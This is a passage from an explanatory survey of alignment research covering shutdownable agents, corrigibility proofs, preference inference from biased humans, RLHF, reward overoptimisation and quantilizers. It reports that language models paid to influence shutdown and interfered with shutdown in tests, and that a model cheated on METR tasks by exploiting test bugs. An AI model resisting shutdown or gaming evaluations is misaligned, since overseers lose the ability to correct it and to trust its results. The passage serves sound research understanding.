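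An update to *Towards Shutdownable Agents* dated 7 October 2026 gives the most recent results. It followed the discovery that the order of the options had partly driven some earlier results with language models. With two standard training algorithms, the grid agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75. The new agents also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 67% and 64%.

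The researchers also trained four language models on 2,048 written choices about when to shut down and how well to do a task. Those choices had definite outcomes. A further test used choices with uncertain outcomes, like the example with the script. The models hadn't seen choices of this kind in training. The table shows how often the models paid to influence shutdown. "Small gain" refers to a separate set of questions where paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

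| Model | Ordinary training | New training | Ordinary, small gain | New, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the direction the theory predicts, and it doesn't seem to have just made them more random. The newly trained models chose to influence shutdown in only 3% to 8% of answers when doing so would also lower the expected score. But a fully neutral model would score 0% in every column, and on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown, which is different from leaving a real switch alone during a long task.

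Thorstad's main objection is that such agents would lose too much performance. Suppose a short trajectory offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that chooses between them at random collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each result only with the best possible result for the chosen length. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense when the time of shutdown is uncertain, as it usually is in the real world, but his group has not yet tested this.

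The proposal also still has trouble with the requirement that utility indifference failed to meet, because it doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid building other agents if doing so looks worthwhile for every trajectory length. One of the researchers told a reader that exact copies would be neutral too, that altering them would take a training process people could watch for, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing. These are reasons to expect less trouble, but they don't prove that the requirement is met.

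Training an agent to be reliably neutral could also turn out to be as hard as aligning it, in which case neutrality would be a poor fail-safe. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train because developers can directly observe how long a trajectory lasts, but often can't tell whether an agent did what people really wanted.

### Other formal work in 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps utility functions but splits them into five parts: deferring to people, preserving access to the switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The task reward is bounded, and the parts are weighted so that no task reward can make up for violating a higher-ranked part. For instance, if doing the task adds at most 1 unit of utility and blocking the switch subtracts 10, the agent never gains by blocking it.

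Nayebi proves that the probability of a safety violation stays bounded even if the agent learns each part with a small error and plans slightly imperfectly. This result comes closer to a usable guarantee than anything in the 2015 paper, and it covers agents that create other agents. Someone would still have to show that the errors are small in the situations the agent will face. A strict ranking might also bring back the problem of an agent that endlessly checks its own switch.

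He also shows that if an adversary can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because it would also have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no procedure can do. Over a fixed, finite period, the question becomes decidable, and an efficient randomised procedure can certify safety.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for elements of all three approaches. With non-Archimedean utilities, some considerations outweigh any amount of others. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), a research plan, proposes making corrigibility the only goal in training, partly by turning a formal measure of it into a reward.

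These papers don't all define success the same way. In *Human Control* (2023), an agent solves the shutdown problem if the human's expected utility isn't negative. An agent could meet that standard and still break one of the five requirements from 2015.

### What the theory predicted, and who has used it

In 2015, when developers could easily stop a faulty system and change it, Soares and colleagues predicted that more capable agents would have reasons to prevent this. Some leading models have since interfered with shutdown in tests, though clearer instructions have often reduced or removed the behaviour.

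This gives the theory limited support. It predicted the direction of the result, but not which models would interfere with shutdown or how often. It also isn't clear that the models interfered for the predicted reason, since a model told to finish a task may not infer that a shutdown request takes priority. Thornley's prediction was more specific. He argued that training agents to lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths would make them less willing to accept a loss to influence shutdown, and the 2026 experiments partly support this.

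Developers have paid more attention to the shutdown problem than to the mathematics proposed for solving it. Anthropic included a test involving shutdown in its 2025 report on Claude 4. Nobody appears to have trained a released model using utility indifference, the off-switch game or Thornley's reward. Thornley's group suggests that companies could start with training environments they already use, add visible ways for an agent to ask for more time or stop early, and apply the new reward there.

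## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

In the off-switch game, how much the robot learned from the human's decision depended on its model of her mistakes. Any system that learns people's values by watching them needs such a model. People smoke every day while wishing they could stop, and they miss deadlines they wanted to meet, so the system has to decide which choices express a preference and which are errors.

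Researchers usually study this problem as *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high score from a given *reward function*, which rates what an agent does. The inverse version infers the reward function from observed behaviour. With that function, a machine could help people in new situations, where copying their past actions would be no use.

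### The dieter and the cake

Suppose a woman tells her friends that she is on a diet, buys books about losing weight, and eats cake every afternoon. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of such behaviour into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is what she would do in every possible situation. At least three pairs fit the dieter's behaviour.

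| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Well | Buy her cake |
| Health | Badly, because she gives in to temptation | Help her avoid cake |
| Nothing in particular | By fixed habit | Nothing |

Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows everything she would do, including what she would say about her diet. The first explanation can account for what she says by adding a wish to be seen as a dieter. Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. For example, she could hate cake and always choose what she likes least.

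### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several hypotheses fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't rule out the absurd explanations.

Suppose the sensible explanation of the dieter, with all her wants and weaknesses, takes 10,000 bits. Running its planner on its reward function gives her behaviour. A little more code turns that behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards, or into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever she would do and 0 for everything else. If the extra code takes 50 bits, the sensible explanation is at most 50 bits shorter than these empty ones. Reversing the reward function and having the planner minimise it gives the same behaviour, and also takes very little extra code. Simplicity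 therefore barely distinguishes between a woman who wants health and one who wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

This proof doesn't rule out that the sensible explanation is shorter than the empty ones. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so an explanation 50 bits shorter would be about 10¹⁵ times as likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is actually much longer, but they offer this as a conjecture.

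Their main reason is that the sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that reproduces the behaviour only has to output the prices, but a sensible explanation also has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures disagree about such judgements, and one person may give different answers depending on the order of the questions. This makes the conjecture plausible, though nobody can prove it without first defining "sensible".

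Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which goals people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. We could assume that what the dieter says when calm counts for more than what she does in front of a cake. No observation of her behaviour could establish this assumption, but the assumption would favour the second explanation.

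It might also help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker with a hand that loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. If we could see that her decision procedure calculated the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure, if any, was calculating the odds.

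Even a correct inference can have unwelcome results. If a system infers what the dieter wants and that she is bad at getting it, it can often do better by her own standards by taking the decision away from her.

### The usual assumption

Most researchers assume that people choose better options more often. The *Boltzmann model* makes this exact. The probability of choosing option a is

P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(b)),

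where U is utility, the sum is over all the options b, and β measures how reliably the person chooses. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. (The off-switch game used the same formula with β upside down, so that a larger β meant a less reliable human.) With two options, it becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*,

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B)))),

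which companies use when they train language models on people's comparisons of answers.

This assumption rules out people who always do the opposite of what they want. It still works when people make random mistakes, because these average out over many choices, but it fails when the mistakes all go in the same direction.

Suppose cake is worth 6 to the dieter as soon as she eats it, and salad is worth 10 in better health a day later. Like many people, she discounts *hyperbolically*, here by dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. At the table, cake is worth 6 to her and salad only 5. If β is 2, she chooses cake 88% of the time. A system that has the correct β but models her errors as random will infer that she values cake 1 unit more than salad, when she values it 4 units less. More observations of the same kind will make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

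If she has to order a week ahead, cake is worth 6/8 = 0.75 and salad 10/9 = 1.11, so she chooses salad 67% of the time. A system with an accurate model of how she discounts could combine the two percentages to recover the original values of 6 and 10.

### Modelling particular biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that models agents with different preferences, beliefs and discount rates, and calculates which of them would probably have behaved as observed. The agents walk around a small grid looking for lunch. A *naive* agent heads for the Vegetarian Cafe, passes a Donut Store and gives in. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

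In one test, an agent ate at the Donut Store twice and at the cafe once, after a detour. A model that allowed only random errors inferred a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 people shown the same three trips agreed. With a margin of error of 7 points, that 54% is weak evidence that most people would agree with the model. The agent might also have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know that the Noodle Shop was closed.

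A known bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe someone choosing a path near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice reveals nothing about her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she wants more.

These inferences depend on assuming the right bias. Rohin Shah and his co-authors give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A system that instead attributed his behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

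### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so one might hope to learn them from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that learned the planner. Because Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that data alone would not be enough, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system knows her goals in some tasks or that she chooses fairly well. Under the second of these alternatives, they trained the network to plan perfectly before adjusting it to her behaviour.

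They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six made no random errors. One of these planned perfectly, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The other six had the same planning habits but also made random errors. Each method inferred a reward function, and its score is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would get by pursuing the inferred function. The table averages these scores over each group of six.

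| How the method interprets choices | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learns the planner and goals together | 87% | 86% |
| Assumes near-perfect choice, but calculates plans exactly | 96% | 48% |

The first four methods use a neural network that only approximates planning. Learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from approximate planning. The table supports this for demonstrators who made no random errors, where exact planning scored 96% even though it ignored their biases. For demonstrators who did make random errors, exact planning with the wrong assumption did much worse than learning the biases.

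When they left out the initial training on perfect planning, the method that learned the planner and goals together scored only about 3%. Theory clearly helped the experiment here, because they already knew from the impossibility result that the method would need an assumption of this kind. They have not shown that the method would work on people, who may also have different biases in different tasks.

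### Mistakes as the result of limited resources

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths's *resource-rational analysis* offers a middle way between listing biases and learning them from scratch. It treats many apparent mistakes as good uses of limited time, memory and attention. Suppose a shopper buys the first jar of sauce she sees, although a cheaper one is on the next shelf. She doesn't necessarily prefer the expensive jar. If comparing prices takes two minutes and saves 20 cents on average, it is worthwhile only if she values her time at less than 10 cents a minute.

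Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend this approach for systems that learn from people. It suggests which mistakes to look for and gives more weight to choices people made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the problem with simplicity, since it favours explanations in which people are trying to do well.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a version in which human biases were the best use of limited computation in the environment where people evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' version doesn't need that assumption, but it still makes a normative one, that people use their limited resources sensibly. Formal theories of bounded rationality contributed little to chess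 programs, but they may be more useful here because the system has to describe a limited reasoner.

### How far a wrong model misleads

Every model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly small errors grow. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. The Boltzmann model, for instance, tolerates a wrong β. If the true value is 2 and the system assumes 1, it will infer differences in utility twice as large as the real ones but still rank the options correctly.

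The inference does not tolerate even a tiny error about how actions affect the world or how the person discounts the future. Both results concern the worst case. For example, suppose a person values each day at 0.90 of the day before, but the system assumes 0.91. The system considers a reward function that includes a reward of 910 for joining a gym and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving the next day. At the assumed rate, these are together worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so her behaviour provides no evidence for or against them. At her real rate, they are worth 910 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 10. If the system happens to include them, it will conclude that she wants to join the gym when she doesn't care about it. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, this imaginary wish would be worth 10,000.

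Few people have preferences like that, and a designer could build a system that avoids inferring them. Skalse and Abate's theorems therefore show that a designer can't assume a nearly correct model of choice gives nearly correct values, but not that a small error will usually be disastrous. The danger is smaller if the system uses the inferred values only in the environment where it inferred them.

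*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system can always fit a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the dieter at the table, this gives cake −0.13 and salad −2.13. These rewards reproduce her choices at the table but would wrongly predict what she would order a week ahead. Watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant, and watching people with different planning horizons can also identify how they discount. But these results require the right model of choice, which Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply.

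Someone new to a town may eat at several bad restaurants before finding one she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer who watches such a learner from the start can infer her preferences. They assume either that her average loss compared with the best policy shrinks towards zero, or that her choices approach those of the Boltzmann model. They prove guarantees for some inference methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

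Some people don't improve in this way. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes confirmation bias as learning more from results that support one's beliefs than from results that contradict them. It argues that standard training makes the bias worse by treating the user as someone who already knows the right answer. A model trained for immediate approval then learns to repeat the user's assumptions.

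*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one comparison to the next. The adjustment depends on the response as well as the situation, so that the system still learns from people who avoided the bias. Suppose two answers differ by 2 units of utility. Under the model, the probability that people choose the better one is 88% with β = 1 but only 55% with β = 0.1, so lowering β for a doubtful choice greatly reduces its influence on what the system learns. But even with a lower β, the choice still counts as weak evidence for the option chosen. If a bias reliably makes people choose the worse option, the system also needs to correct for the direction of the bias.

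### Learning norms from text

Language models might seem to make much of this unnecessary. Anyone who heard about the dieter would guess that she wants to be healthier and finds cake hard to resist. People have written a great deal about temptation, regret and broken resolutions, and a model trained on that text can make the same guess without anyone programming a theory of bias. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may approximate the meaning of many value-laden words, such as "helpful" and "honest", because the models learn how people use those words.

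This is a strong practical reply, and compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Text contains people's judgements about which choices are mistakes, and those judgements carry the normative assumptions that behaviour lacks. A developer still has to decide whether to trust those judgements, and whose to follow when people disagree. A model can also describe what the dieter wants without being disposed to help her get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues noted in 2024 that even strong models had trouble reproducing human judgements on subtle moral questions. Models have improved since then, but comparing their answers with human judgements can't show whether they are right on questions that people have never considered.

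### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that AI systems shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. If the dieter chooses salad today, she may be thinking of her health, or the cake may look stale. Her reason affects whether she would accept a fresh fruit tart. People construct their preferences from such reasons, so a system that learns only the preferences may extend them to new choices in ways those people would reject.

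People can also have preferential gaps, like the ones Thornley wants to train into agents. Someone may have such a gap between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A utility function can't represent this gap, so it would misrepresent her preferences no matter how carefully the system inferred it. Preferences also change over time, and some are morally unacceptable.

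They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. This works better in some cases, including the dieter's. Her assistant could order the cake she asks for, remind her of her diet if she has asked it to, and refuse to trick her into choosing either food, without having to work out whether she truly prefers cake or salad.

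But the proposal doesn't remove the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that judging whether an action is helpful involves estimating the goals of the person being helped. They also accept ordinary reward functions for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh one value against another. The dieter's cake is part of her groceries, so even for that task the system needs a way to distinguish what she wants from what she tends to buy.

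## Training on human feedback: alignment work done without the theory

AI companies ask people which of two answers is better and train language models to give the kind of answer people choose. They assume that the choices are mostly right, rather than waiting for a reliable way to infer what people want from what they tend to choose. This is the strongest case for going ahead without a theory of agents, because the method turned raw language models into useful assistants without anyone first having to define an agent or solve the five-and-ten problem.

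### Learning a score from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train systems on tasks that people can judge but can't easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Their method uses two neural networks, a *policy* that chooses actions and a *reward model* that scores them. Three processes run side by side:

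1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores from the reward model.
2. A person watches two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. She can also call them equal or say that she can't compare them.
3. A training program adjusts the reward model so that its scores predict her choices.

The scores predict choices through the Bradley–Terry model, with an allowance for people answering at random 10% of the time.

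On eight simulated robotics tasks, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true score after 700 comparisons. Seven Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 comparisons from people it matched or beat ordinary training on some of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. The contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. The robot learned its backflip without a written definition of one, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

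When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using comparisons collected only at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on and on. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and the policy had moved on to behaviour that the comparisons did not cover. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

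### From games to language models

OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, and the last stage needed no new human labels.

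The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 about 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

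InstructGPT often followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its feedback contained few examples of either. This matters for the dispute because a method that worked only on the kinds of prompt people had rated would be a poor start on alignment. But Ouyang and colleagues say the model follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and don't claim that it has learned human values.

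### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* warns developers not to optimise such a proxy too much. To find the limit, someone has to compare the proxy with real quality repeatedly, which requires expensive human judgements.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as real quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

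They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which samples n answers from the language model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)],

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the probability after optimisation. This section calls it *drift*. Suppose a model answers yes or no equally often before training and answers yes 90% of the time afterwards. Its drift is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

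With d = √D, the curves that fitted the gain in real quality were

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Drift for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can work out how many answers it takes to reach each point on the curve. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in real quality |
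|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Here a developer who picks the answer with the highest proxy score out of 24 million does no better than one who takes the first answer. The proxy scores keep rising, so she would not see the problem from them.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved answers and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so an amount of drift that is safe for one method may be wasteful or dangerous for another.

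Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the comparisons. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because they usually are, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is real quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be about 1 point above average in real quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers would therefore still improve quality, by about half as much as it raises the score.

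The design used by Gao and colleagues leaves out two problems that matter to theorists. One is the difference between what people choose and what they want, for which the paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann. The other is deliberate manipulation of the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

### What researchers have found since

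Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in quality with these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for real quality. The reinforcement learning formula also fits the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

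Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the safe amount of drift depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy learns from M comparisons. A drift of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data impose a separate ceiling. The policy knows nothing about answers that nobody compared, so at best it finds the best of the 2M or fewer answers in the data. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every compared answer is relevant to the prompt, the ceiling is

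σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)).

It is about 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%. Developers should therefore let the drift K grow roughly as log M. Drift beyond that can't improve the answers and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best quality reached and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to choose between them. Larger proxies favoured √log M more clearly. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

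Other researchers try to make the proxy safer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that looks unlike the model's typical answers. If an ordinary answer scores 5 with a penalty of 0.5, and a strange one scores 8 with a penalty of 4, the ordinary answer ends up higher, at 4.5 to 4. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a limit on drift than without one. With a reward model trained to be pessimistic about unfamiliar answers, the limit was no longer necessary. Both remedies depend on recognising which answers are unfamiliar, so they can miss a harmful answer that looks normal.

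### Taylor's cap and the engineers' penalty

The concept that practice exposed is a limit on how hard to optimise a proxy. Jessica Taylor had already proposed one on theoretical grounds, seven years before Gao and colleagues published their measurements. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her *quantilizer*, an agent that ranks ordinary actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the top fraction q. If γ(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, such as the chance that a person would take it, the quantilizer's probability is

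Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

The quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in ordinary behaviour. Suppose one ordinary action in a million would be a disaster, and the quantilizer samples from the top tenth (q = 0.1). The chance of disaster is then at most 0.000001/0.1, or one in 100,000, even if the disaster has the highest utility of any action. Taylor also proved that the expected harm from relying on the quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected harm from ordinary behaviour, however harmful each action is. No other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

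Engineers who train language models usually subtract a penalty for drift instead. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the standard objective, which is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[U(π)] − λD(π‖π₀),

where U is the proxy score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy that does this best gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a) × e^(U(a)/λ). A high score therefore multiplies an answer's probability, and nothing caps the multiplier.

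For example, suppose every ordinary answer scores 0 and one answer in a million is a disaster that the reward model overrates. With λ = 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Mistaken score of the disaster | With the drift penalty | With the top-tenth quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 15 | about 3 in 4 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | over 99% | 1 in 100,000 |

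Raising λ to 4 would bring the last row down to 1 in 6,700, but it would also make the policy respond less to correct scores.

Limiting total drift doesn't give the same protection either. A quantilizer that samples from the top tenth of actions has a drift of at most log(1/q), or about 2.3. A policy that only has to keep its drift below 2.3 could choose the one-in-a-million disaster about 20% of the time, because drift is an average over all actions and limiting it doesn't restrict each action the way a quantilizer does.

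Best-of-n does have a cap like Taylor's, because it can pick only from the n answers sampled. If one answer in a million is disastrous, the best of ten will be disastrous at most once in 100,000 times. So when n is small, one of the simplest methods engineers use gives nearly the guarantee Taylor wanted. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also works out the highest reward that any policy can reach for a given drift, and in its experiments best-of-n came close to that limit throughout.

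Gao and colleagues cite Taylor's paper among earlier proposals for reducing over-optimisation. But engineers seem to have taken the drift penalty from reinforcement learning, where it keeps a policy close to the data it learns from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited the drift but gave no better answers for the same amount of drift, though they thought this result might depend on their settings.

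### When each safeguard fails

Both safeguards rely on the starting behaviour being fairly safe. If one in twenty ordinary actions is harmful, a top-tenth quantilizer might choose a harmful action half the time.

The quantilizer's cap also applies to only one choice at a time. Suppose a disaster takes six independent steps, each of which people take one time in ten. People would then cause it once in a million tries. A quantilizer that makes six separate choices could take the dangerous step every time, since each step could be exactly the top tenth of ordinary actions. MIRI reports this weakness in repeated games. A language model that picked each word this way would soon lose the protection, so the developer would have to apply the cap to whole answers or plans.

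The safety guarantee also limits how useful a quantilizer can be. If only one ordinary action in a billion would solve a problem, the quantilizer has to sample from roughly the top billionth to find it. The cap on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster is then 1,000, which rules nothing out because probabilities can't exceed 1. A quantilizer is therefore safest when people could nearly do the job themselves. The forum page *Quantilization* calls it more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That looks less true now, because a pre-trained language model supplies a distribution of roughly human answers, and a developer could sample a thousand of them and pick at random from the best hundred.

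The penalty can itself fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little drift.

For example, suppose one answer in a million mistakenly gets a score of 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10, with a drift of about 0.08. If instead one answer in a trillion mistakenly gets a score of 1,000,000, giving those answers one time in 100,000 also raises the average by about 10, but with a drift of only 0.00015. Almost all the policy's answers are the same as before, so real quality hardly changes while the score goes up.

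This trick gains almost nothing when errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 1, the one-in-a-million error is a little under 5, and giving such answers 1% of the time adds about 0.05. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors and real quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets real quality grow without limit. However, they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

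Heavy tails can make a quantilizer useless, even though its cap still holds because it uses only the ranking of actions. Kwa and colleagues also consider choosing at random among answers that score above a high threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails, the answers above a very high threshold are no better on average than ordinary ones, because nearly all of them owe their high scores to error.

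So far there is little evidence that real reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues tested one small and one medium-sized model, and scores on realistic text looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for strange strings of text with very high scores. Giving the best one 1% of the time would have caused a drift of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. However, they measured only the scores, and the errors in those scores may have heavier tails. Future reward signals may also behave differently. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the score.

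A policy can do badly even without heavy tails. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that when the starting model only approximately imitates people, we should expect some policies to drift moderately from it and score highly while their real quality is low. It proposes a starting model that requests human help when uncertain, which would limit the damage but take more human time.

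### Scores as targets in 2026

Developers now judge models by their success on long tasks as well as by people's opinions of their answers, and these measures are proxies too. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take on software tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The estimate depends on how METR counts attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method.

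| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

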